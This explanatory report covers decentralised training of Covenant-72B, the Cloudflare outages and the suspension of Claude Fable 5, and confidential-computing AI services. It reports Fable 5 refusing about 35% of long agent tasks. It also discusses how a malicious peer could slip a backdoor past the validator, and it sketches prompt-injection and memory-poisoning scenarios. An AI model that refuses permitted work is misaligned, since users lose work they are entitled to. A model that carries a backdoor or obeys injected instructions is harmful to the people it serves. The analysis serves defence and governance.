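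LLaMA-2-70B was almost three years old when Covenant-72B appeared. Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which trains its models in data centres, but the benchmark scores support his assessment. They also show that strangers can train a working model of this size together, which nobody had done before.

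### What the validator can miss

Gauntlet's loss tests should catch peers that send random numbers or make the model worse. In simulations, a peer that trained on twice as much data earned a higher rating than an ordinary one, and a peer whose model was three rounds out of date fell behind.

A backdoor is harder to detect this way because it needn't affect the loss on ordinary text, which almost never contains the trigger. A malicious peer could train properly on its assigned data, mix in some poisoned documents, and send an update that passes every test.

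Each peer processes 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens per round, or about 11.8 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 4% of what one peer processes in a round. Averaging with other peers' updates would weaken the effect of such documents, and SparseLoCo might drop some of the changes they cause. But an attacker could include poisoned documents in every round for three months. One peer also supplies about a seventeenth of the average update, compared with 1 part in 6,500 for one phone in a Gboard round.

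Neither paper on Gauntlet tests such an attack, so nobody knows how well it would work. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related experiment in which one attacker among 16 machines spread a backdoor that made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse any request containing a trigger word. For twelve rounds, the backdoor had almost no effect on even the worst-affected honest machine, but then its success rate climbed sharply. Those machines exchanged updates only with their neighbours and had no validator, so Covenant's peers might have been better protected. The result still suggests that a clean test early in a run is weak evidence that the finished model will be free of backdoors.

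Lidin and colleagues concede that a malicious peer could escape detection, or could do damage with one bad update before its score falls. In their 1.2-billion-parameter run, 15 peers contributed in each round but the validators could test only five. At least ten updates per round therefore entered the model without a loss test, which a peer with a good record could exploit.

Checking the training itself would be more reliable. A validator could repeat part of a peer's work and compare the results, but Gauntlet deliberately lets peers change their data and settings to improve their scores, so the validator doesn't know what result to expect. Looking for suspicious patterns in the updates may not be enough either. *PoTS* (2025) reports that an earlier method that used changes in the parameters and the loss to detect unauthorised training data failed to detect backdoors.

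Gauntlet also has to read each peer's update separately, which secure aggregation would prevent. This mattered little for Covenant-72B because it was trained mainly on public web pages. Hospitals could not safely use the same system for patient records, since Suliman and Leith showed that an update can reveal the text it was computed from.

### Who controls the validator

Bittensor has several validators, and each must deposit tokens that it can lose for behaving dishonestly. The network combines their scores to decide how much each peer earns. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, however, only the validator with the largest deposit chose which peers contributed to the model. A peer could combine a different set of updates, but its model would then drift from the validator's and its score would fall. The designers said later versions could share this power among validators.

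Covenant AI also had considerable control over the run. It chose the training data and changed the learning rate when progress slowed. All updates passed through storage operated by Cloudflare, a large internet company, so the run depended on Cloudflare's reliability. Anyone with the right chips could join, but a few organisations could still have changed or stopped the training.

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively ran it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare claimed that Steeves controlled the three-person group that approves Bittensor's upgrades. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets (its parts of the network), restricting the company's control of its own chat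 channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put pressure on it.

Steeves rejected these accusations the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he said he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales were worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrades.

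These reports don't establish who was right. But Steeves said his sales affected payments to the subnets, as any purchase or sale on Bittensor does. Investors can therefore reduce the funding for a training run without touching any of its machines. The price of Bittensor's main token fell 15% within two hours of Covenant's announcement.

### The next model on the same subnet

Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere. A competition on Subnet 3, which Covenant AI had left, ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and produced a smaller model with 8.6 billion parameters. The model's information page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, lists Steeves as first author of the technical report.

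Participants in the competition trained their own versions of the current best model instead of combining updates, and a new version replaced that model if its loss on a sample of text was clearly lower. This happened 203 times in 2,163 contests. The page gives Teutonic-I an average of 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, but nobody has independently reproduced these results.

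This design offers even less protection against backdoors. Each winning model comes from a single participant, so no honest updates can dilute a backdoor, although later winners might weaken it through further training. The page does not name the competition's 12 datasets or document any safety training. It advises anyone who deploys the model to add their own tests and safeguards.

### The scale of the run

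By the standard estimate, training Covenant-72B took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimates for the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. The table compares the run with other training runs, two legal thresholds, and two rough estimates by Epoch AI of how large decentralised training could become.

| | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
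|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | one-eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| 100 days on a network the size of Folding@home | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 40 times |
| California's law on frontier models (SB 53) | 10²⁶ | about 200 times |
| Largest models of 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 times |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ | about 6,000 times |

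In December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still in training, Epoch AI reported that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems can be solved but doubts that decentralised projects will obtain enough chips this decade. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, is the largest project of its kind so far. At its peak, it had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Matching the scale of Bitcoin would require about $30 billion of equipment.

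Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In experiments with DiLoCo, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI calculates that if that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a conventional one to produce an equally good model.

The finished run suggests that growth may be slower than the forecast assumed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant's network was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than the largest data centres could. But the run's 4.8 × 10²³ operations over three months average only about 6 × 10¹⁶ per second, which makes the gap closer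 to 5,000 times.

A decentralised model could still pass a legal threshold long before it reached the frontier. If training compute grew 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about a year. If it grew fivefold a year, that would take about two years. The AI Act would then require the model's provider to assess and reduce the risks, but a network of strangers may not have an obvious provider.

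### Inspecting and stopping a run

Laws based on computing power are easiest to enforce when training takes place in a few large data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways to spread training across more locations. In distributed training, one organisation uses several sites, as Google did with Decoupled DiLoCo. Decentralised training uses computers from many contributors and has no central coordinator. A government can order a company to stop a distributed run, but a fully decentralised run would have nobody to receive the order. The machines would coordinate with one another and replace any that disappeared.

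Training methods that need little communication could also help a single developer hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies, so that each one sees only a small customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. In the Covenant run, each of the roughly 17 contributing places accounted for about 3 × 10²² operations, far below either threshold in the table. Cloud companies might notice customers exchanging data at regular intervals, but the developer could vary the timing to disguise the pattern, and the companies would have to share information with one another to see the whole run.

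*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more pessimistic critic, Mueller, who argues that computing for AI is just distributed computing. He considers governing it unrealistic because that would require control over all distributed computing infrastructure. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

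Covenant-72B provides only limited support for these fears. An authority that wanted to stop the training run could have gone to Covenant AI, Cloudflare or the operator of the leading validator. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised. Covenant's wasn't either, although developers are working towards that goal. The run also needed at least 160 advanced chips at full participation. Low-communication methods allow chips to be in different places but don't reduce the number a developer needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

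Supporters see the lack of central control as a benefit. If a few companies own all the powerful models, they can decide who may use them and for what. Shared training could give people and smaller countries models of their own, and could draw on private data that owners would never hand to an AI company. Covenant AI released its model under an open licence, so anyone can study or adapt it. But only those who owned or rented expensive chips could take part in the training, and the dispute with Steeves shows that power can concentrate in an open network too. The run did not use private data, and doing so would be difficult because Gauntlet has to read every update.

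Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and society has time to prepare defences. That argument fits Covenant-72B, which adds little danger when much stronger open models already exist. The argument would be weaker for a future system that matched the best models of its time, because authorities could neither inspect the training nor recall the model afterwards. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of specialised hardware, usually in data centres, where a government could intervene. But developers are already working on ways to run models across strangers' machines too.

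## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 and the sudden loss of hosted models

Most people use large AI models over the internet, on machines owned by the developer or a cloud company. They can lose access because something breaks between them and the model, or because someone withdraws the model. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for other companies' websites, cut off the ChatGPT and Claude websites for about three hours. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for about 18 days after an order from the US government. A backup model can reduce the disruption in both cases, but it may have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces.

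### A file that was too large

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. The company does this for about a fifth of all websites, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). Every request passes through a program called a proxy, part of which uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits used to calculate the score. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots.

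*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the fault to a change engineers made to a database's permissions. The change gave the program that builds the feature file access to a second copy of a table. The program did not specify which copy to read, so it listed features from both. The proxy had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled, which would give only about 120 features, so it must have grown more than that.

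| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to an older proxy |
| 13:37 | Work concentrates on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop new files from going out |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place worldwide, and most traffic recovers |
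| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down by coincidence, which added to the suspicion.

Accounts of the timing differ. Cloudflare's report puts the first failures at 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded them from about 11:30. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, but the report's timeline shows three hours of major disruption.

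The AI models kept running. OpenAI reported errors on its websites from 11:30 to 14:40 UTC, while its mobile apps and its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, worked normally. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, lists only the Claude website, from 12:03 to 15:20. Neither company named Cloudflare, but both blamed an outside supplier, and Semafor reported that the Cloudflare outage had affected both companies' chatbots. A fault in a model can affect more services. The next day, Anthropic's *Increased error rate on Claude 4 Sonnet* (2025) listed problems with the website, the developer console, the API and the programming tool Claude Code.

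### Failing open and failing closed

A service fails closed if it stops when one of its safeguards breaks, and fails open if it continues without the safeguard. On 18 November, some parts of Cloudflare failed closed and others failed open.

| Part of Cloudflare | What it lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | A usable feature file | Visitors saw an error page |
| Old proxy | A usable feature file | Every visitor got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned people away |
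| Access, which checks logins to companies' applications | The proxy it relied on | Most people could not log in, but existing sessions continued |
| Email Security | A source of information about senders | Email still arrived, but spam detection was less accurate |

The new proxy failed closed by accident. Its programmers had assumed that the file would always load and used a command that stops the program if it doesn't. The old proxy kept running but gave traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that did not use bot scores were unaffected, but for those that blocked bots, the zero score had much the same effect as failing closed.

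Whether a system should fail open or closed depends on which mistake does more harm. Letting some bots through for a few hours is usually better than shutting down a website, so Cloudflare now plans for its bot detector to fail open. A login check should fail closed, because failing open would admit anyone. The same reasoning applies to the filters that stop an AI model from helping with cyberattacks. If such a filter crashes, failing open leaves the model available to attackers, while failing closed also blocks harmless questions. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the filter.

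In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now "fail stale" where possible, meaning that they reject an unreadable file and keep using the last good one. They fail open or closed only if no good file is available. An hour-old list of bot features is nearly as useful as a new one, but an old list of revoked passwords would be more dangerous because it could let in someone whose access a company had just removed.

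The old proxy also had a programming error, one that did not affect the new proxy, and it caused a second outage in December. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that engineers triggered this long-standing error when they switched off an internal testing tool. About 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for 25 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records an outage of the Claude website that morning, which an "upstream provider" fixed. The timing is consistent with the Cloudflare outage, although Anthropic did not name the provider.

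### Keeping a service running

A common precaution is to run replicas, or copies of a service, in separate regions, so that a power cut in one leaves the others working. However, a faulty configuration shared by all the replicas can break them at once. Cloudflare has data centres in hundreds of cities, but this did not help in November because they all received the same bad file.

Staged rollout addresses that problem. Cloudflare already released new software to its own employees first, then to a growing share of customers, and automatically reversed the release if errors rose. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Since the outages, Cloudflare has released most configuration changes gradually too. It says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. But gradual release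 may also delay urgent defences, and both outages began with changes connected to security.

Engineers also need access to the controls during an outage. In November 2025, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare's own security checks slowed its staff for similar reasons. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

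Companies that build products on someone else's model can switch to another provider. Their software stops calling the first provider after several failed requests in a row and sends new requests to the second. Retrying may work if the fault lasts a few seconds, but not if the provider has withdrawn the model. In *Build for the Off Switch*, Nieboer advises companies to keep their prompts, tests and stored information independent of any one provider. They can then check in advance whether the backup works well enough, since two models may respond differently to the same prompt.

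A company can run a smaller model on its own computers as a further backup. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the company can keep a copy that works without an internet connection and that nobody can withdraw remotely. But the smaller model may be less capable, and the company has to pay for hardware that goes unused much of the time.

The last resort is to keep operating with fewer functions. A shop whose chatbot loses its model could still use ordinary software to show customers their orders and the shop's opening hours, and queue other questions for staff. The shop has to decide beforehand which functions matter most and make sure they don't depend on the model.

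### What a second provider adds

Suppose that two providers are each available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are independent and switching is instant, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

The combined service is therefore available 99.9975% of the time and down for only 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that users reach both providers through one network, which itself fails 0.3% of the time. The service works only if the network is up and at least one provider is too:

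availability = 0.997 × (1 − 0.000025) ≈ 0.99698

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, no network failures | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers, no network failures | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| One provider behind the network | 99.20% | 70 hours |
| Two providers behind the same network | 99.70% | 26.5 hours |

The second provider still removes more than half of the downtime, but nearly all of what remains comes from the network. A third provider behind the same network would reduce downtime by only another 13 minutes a year, so a second network would be a better use of the money. If the original 99.5% already included the network's failures, downtime with two providers would be almost the same, about 26.3 hours a year.

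A three-hour outage like Cloudflare's is about 0.03% of a year, so the example's network failure rate of 0.3% is higher than one such outage would produce. The example does match what happened to people using a browser on 18 November, because switching from the ChatGPT website to the Claude website would not have helped them. Switching to OpenAI's API would have helped, because it did not fail.

Shared dependencies can be hard to find. ThousandEyes reported that a Google Cloud outage in June 2025 also disrupted some Cloudflare services. A company that used one as a backup for the other might have lost both. Extra demand can also spread a failure from one provider to another. When Cloudflare recovered in November, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard for most of an hour. A backup provider could face a similar surge if thousands of companies switched to it at once.

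### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A second provider also helps when a model is deliberately withdrawn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export controls, the rules on what may go to foreign countries or citizens. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI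 access, risks of dependence*, the head of an Indian software company says users lost access within ninety minutes.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality. Such controls might have allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans during the suspension, but they would also require millions of people to prove their identity to use a chatbot, which would reduce their privacy.

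The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. This account comes from a company that opposed the order. Business Standard also cites press reports that US officials worried about access to Mythos by a group linked to China, so the Amazon report may not have been the only reason for the order.

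The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* reports that the US government had also blocked the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. A delayed release disrupts users less than a withdrawal, because few of them have built anything on the model yet.

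### Where the users went

The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, calculated each company's share of OpenRouter's traffic.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
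| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Total traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The article gives weak evidence for its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's users because of the suspension. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a much cheaper model, on 16 June. Traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was below its usual level in the three days after the suspension and rose only on the day of the launch. The zeros for GLM also look wrong, since it had almost 2% of traffic in early June according to the article's daily figures.

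Anthropic's share fell, but total traffic grew, and its models processed about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Many customers evidently kept using its other models. OpenRouter is only one route to these models, and its figures don't track individual users.

Some companies promoted their own alternatives. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, from the programming tools company Kilo, reported that MiniMax M3 had become the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter since the suspension, but MiniMax's share across OpenRouter as a whole fell over the same period. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. A model that had been in use for a year would probably be much harder to replace.

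### When the backup has weaker safeguards

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective in tests before the launch than those of any earlier model. If so, people who switched to an older model during the suspension had weaker safeguards. That did not necessarily increase the danger, because a less capable model can also do less harm. Anthropic's tests support this only for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, where switching models made little difference. Anthropic's account includes no figures on misuse during the suspension, so the overall effect on safety is unknown.

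When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic now notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests imply that Opus 4.8 could do some of the security work that the filter blocks, unless its own safeguards stop it. This fallback therefore makes sense for withholding abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it is a poor way to withhold those that both models share.

Switching can also happen in the middle of a task. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, testers using a set of long tasks for AI agents found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them and handed work over to Opus 4.8 partway through. The testers noticed because they were checking, but a company that leaves an agent to work overnight may not realise until morning that a different model finished the job.

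The risk is probably greater when a company's software switches between providers automatically, although this is an inference and not a finding from either case. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. Its usual model ignores instructions hidden in an email, but the backup sometimes follows them. An attacker could wait for an outage, or cause one, and then send such an email. The company could run the same safety tests on both models and require a person to approve refunds whenever the backup is running.

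Switching to a backup can also weaken privacy. Kilo acknowledges that a Chinese company hosts MiniMax M3's own API, which raises questions about who controls the data. Customers can avoid this by running the model themselves. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. A hospital that has approved one provider's rules for patient records can't assume that its backup provider follows the same rules.

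### Whether easy switching makes withdrawal cheaper

If customers can switch without much trouble, withdrawing an unsafe model does them less harm, and the developer should face less pressure to keep it running. But the developer loses income if they switch to a competitor, so it has a stronger incentive to withdraw the model if they would move to one of its own older models instead.

The Fable 5 case offers a little evidence for both effects. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter stayed above its pre-launch level, which suggests that its older models kept many customers. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought in July that OpenAI was gaining users because of uncertainty over access to Fable 5. That uncertainty came from Anthropic's changing limits on subscribers' use of the model as well as from the suspension.

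Neither observation shows that easy switching would lead a developer to withdraw a model voluntarily. Anthropic acted under a legal order, argued that the model was safe enough to keep, and could not have refused on the grounds that its customers lacked a backup. A better test would be a case in which a developer found a serious fault itself and had to decide whether to withdraw the model and lose revenue.

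Withdrawing a model is also less effective when users keep backup copies on their own computers. Such a copy keeps a hospital running through a network failure, but the developer can't recall it if the model later proves dangerous. Competition remains a problem for hosted models, because a developer that withdraws one may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same fault. Anthropic has called for legally binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Such rules could reduce that disadvantage if regulators enforced them against all developers at the same time.

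## Cloud services built so that the operator cannot read the data

A company that hosts an AI model can usually read what its customers send. Encryption protects a request as it crosses the internet and when it is stored on disk, but the model needs the request in readable form, so anyone with enough control over the machine can look at it during the computation. Apple, Google and the Canadian company Cohere now run services that use special hardware to prevent this. In most tests, such hardware slows a model by between 1% and 18%. It protects well against a dishonest employee or an intruder on the network, but much less well against someone who can open up the machine.

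### How a processor keeps data from its owner

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts data while it is being processed. On servers, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with others, and the host software that manages it can normally read all its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt that memory with keys that the host software never receives.

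Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connection to the processor. If several GPUs share a model, they also encrypt the data they send one another.

A remote customer cannot see whether any of this is switched on, so the hardware provides a signed report, called an attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software. Suppose the approved software has the fingerprint 7c41 (real ones are much longer). The processor signs a statement that it is a genuine chip running software 7c41, and that messages for this software should be encrypted with a certain public key. The customer's device checks the signature,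 compares the fingerprint with the approved one, and encrypts its request with that key. If an engineer adds a line of code that saves a copy of every request, the fingerprint changes and the device sends nothing.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple (2024) announced Private Cloud Compute on 10 June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The original version runs on servers, called nodes, that Apple built around its own chips and a stripped-down version of the iPhone's operating system. It does not use Intel's or AMD's technology. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the design.

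| Requirement | Meaning | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | The node deletes the data after answering, and its disk gets new random encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends on technical limits instead of company policy | Equipment outside the protected nodes has no keys to decrypt requests |
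| No privileged access | Staff cannot get round the protections, even in an emergency | Nodes have no remote login or debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot pick out one user without attacking the whole system | Requests carry no identity, and only a few nodes can decrypt each one |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check that the running software is the software they inspected | A public log lists every version |

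Suppose Ana asks her phone to summarise a long exchange of emails with her doctor, and the task needs a larger model than the phone can run. The phone prepares a request containing the text, the choice of model and some settings, and attaches a single-use credential to show that the request comes from a legitimate device. The credential relies on blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. The issuer can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell whose token it was.

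The request travels through a relay that another company runs, so Apple's servers do not receive Ana's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which distributes work, then returns a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. It has no information that identifies Ana, so it cannot steer her request to a particular node.

Ana's phone checks the certificate and attestation of each suggested node and encrypts the request so that only the nodes that pass can read it. One of those nodes decrypts the emails, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. It also periodically recycles the memory areas that held users' data, in case a programming error left any behind.

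Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might take over a node despite these protections. If there were 1,000 nodes, and each request went to 10 nodes chosen at random, one compromised node could decrypt about 1% of requests. An attacker who wanted Ana's emails would have to wait for them to reach that node by chance. Her request isn't labeled with her name, although the emails in it might identify her.

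### The public software log

Attestation gives Ana a fingerprint of the software, but she cannot work out from it what the software does. Apple therefore publishes the software and lists the fingerprint of every version in a public, append-only log, so that researchers can check the software against its entry. Anyone can detect an attempt to remove an entry. Apple's devices send data only to nodes whose software appears in the log.

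This arrangement does more to deter cheating than to prevent it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so a phone may send requests to servers running code that no outsider has yet examined. A version that secretly copied requests could run in the meantime, but the log would hold a permanent record of it. Apple would then have to publish the incriminating code or explain why it was missing.

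Apple publishes most of the software as compiled code, which is harder to study than source code, but it has released the source code of some important parts. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, these include the program on the user's device that checks attestations and the filter that controls which log messages may leave a node. Researchers can also run a simulated node on a Mac, and Apple pays them for finding serious flaws.

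### Apple's software on Google's machines

On 8 June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). The servers there use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip called Titan. The expansion covers demanding tasks, such as those in which a model uses other software on the user's behalf.

Apple no longer makes the hardware or guards the building in this arrangement. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures to compensate. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak data if compromised, it also requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen or faulty signing key is not enough to fool a device. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions it has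 approved.

Apple started without the full set of protections and planned to add the rest gradually over a summer test period, so the written design is not evidence of what protected the earliest users.

### Google's own service

Google had already expected to rely more on TEEs for Gboard's larger features, and in November 2025 it launched a service similar to Apple's. Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that nobody else can access a user's data, "not even Google". The service runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive and direct requests use AMD's SEV-SNP, while the TPU machines have a separate hardened design with similar properties. As in Apple's system, an outside relay hides the user's internet address, and staff cannot log in to the machines that process requests.

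Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine its Private AI Compute system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarise 100 days of work by ten consultants in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They conclude that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but that Google could still expose their data if the organisation as a whole decided to.

The weak point was how a phone recognised a genuine server. Apple's devices check a node's attestation against the public log themselves. In the version that NCC Group reviewed, the phone instead relied on a fixed public key belonging to Google. Google's internal key store would use the matching private key only for a server with a valid authorisation token, which another internal system, Borg Prime, issued after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore depended on Google to do the check. Google could make Borg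 Prime issue a false token to an altered server that copied requests elsewhere, and the phone would not detect it.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a chip's designer will unavoidably have some power of this kind, because a chip must have access to the data it computes on and the designer could build in a way to send that data out. The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs the chips in its original nodes, although Apple's public log makes software changes harder to hide than they were in Google's first version.

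The auditors also found smaller flaws. For example, someone who observed the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to work out which user had sent a request. The auditors rated this as hard to exploit, and Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users hides individual requests. The audit did not cover AMD's technology or the phone apps.

In 2025, Google published fingerprints of its server software and said it would let outside experts inspect the attestations. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of the software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check that the software is authentic before sending personal data, which would bring the design closer to Apple's.

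### What changes when the service remembers

Google's service originally kept nothing once a task ended. That made it simple to reason about, because an attacker who broke in could not read requests from earlier tasks. However, the assistant could not remember those tasks either. In September 2026, Google announced a plan for a memory shared across a user's devices. Someone could look at assembly instructions through smart glasses, for example, and later bring them up on a laptop.

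Each user will have an encrypted database in Google's cloud, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs data from it, the device opens an encrypted connection to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, adds any new data and encrypts the database again. Help Net Security notes that Google presents the uses as examples of what the design could do, not as features available now.

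The stored data should be useless to someone who steals the database without the keys. But an attacker who compromised the TEE would see Ana's current question and could now also see months of earlier context, since the model needs some or all of it in readable form. The keys also become more valuable. If Ana loses every device that holds them, she presumably loses her stored context too, unless Google provides a way to recover the keys, which an attacker could try to abuse.

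Memory could also make an attack on the model last longer. An email with hidden instructions might mislead an assistant without memory once. If an assistant with memory saved those instructions as a fact about Ana, they could affect its answers for months, and Google's staff could not search the database to find them. The design makes this possible, but no one has reported it happening.

### Cohere's service for businesses

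Businesses have become more cautious about what data AI providers keep. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention rules. Cohere already offered Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate installation of Cohere's models. On 16 September 2026, it added a version that uses TEEs, at no extra charge.

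The service combines a confidential virtual machine from Intel or AMD with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read the data. It has registered the approved fingerprints with Intel, which confirms at startup that each virtual machine matches them. Cohere also plans to publish the source code of all the software that runs the models, so that auditors can look for anything that saves or leaks requests. That would go further than Apple, which has published only part of its source code.

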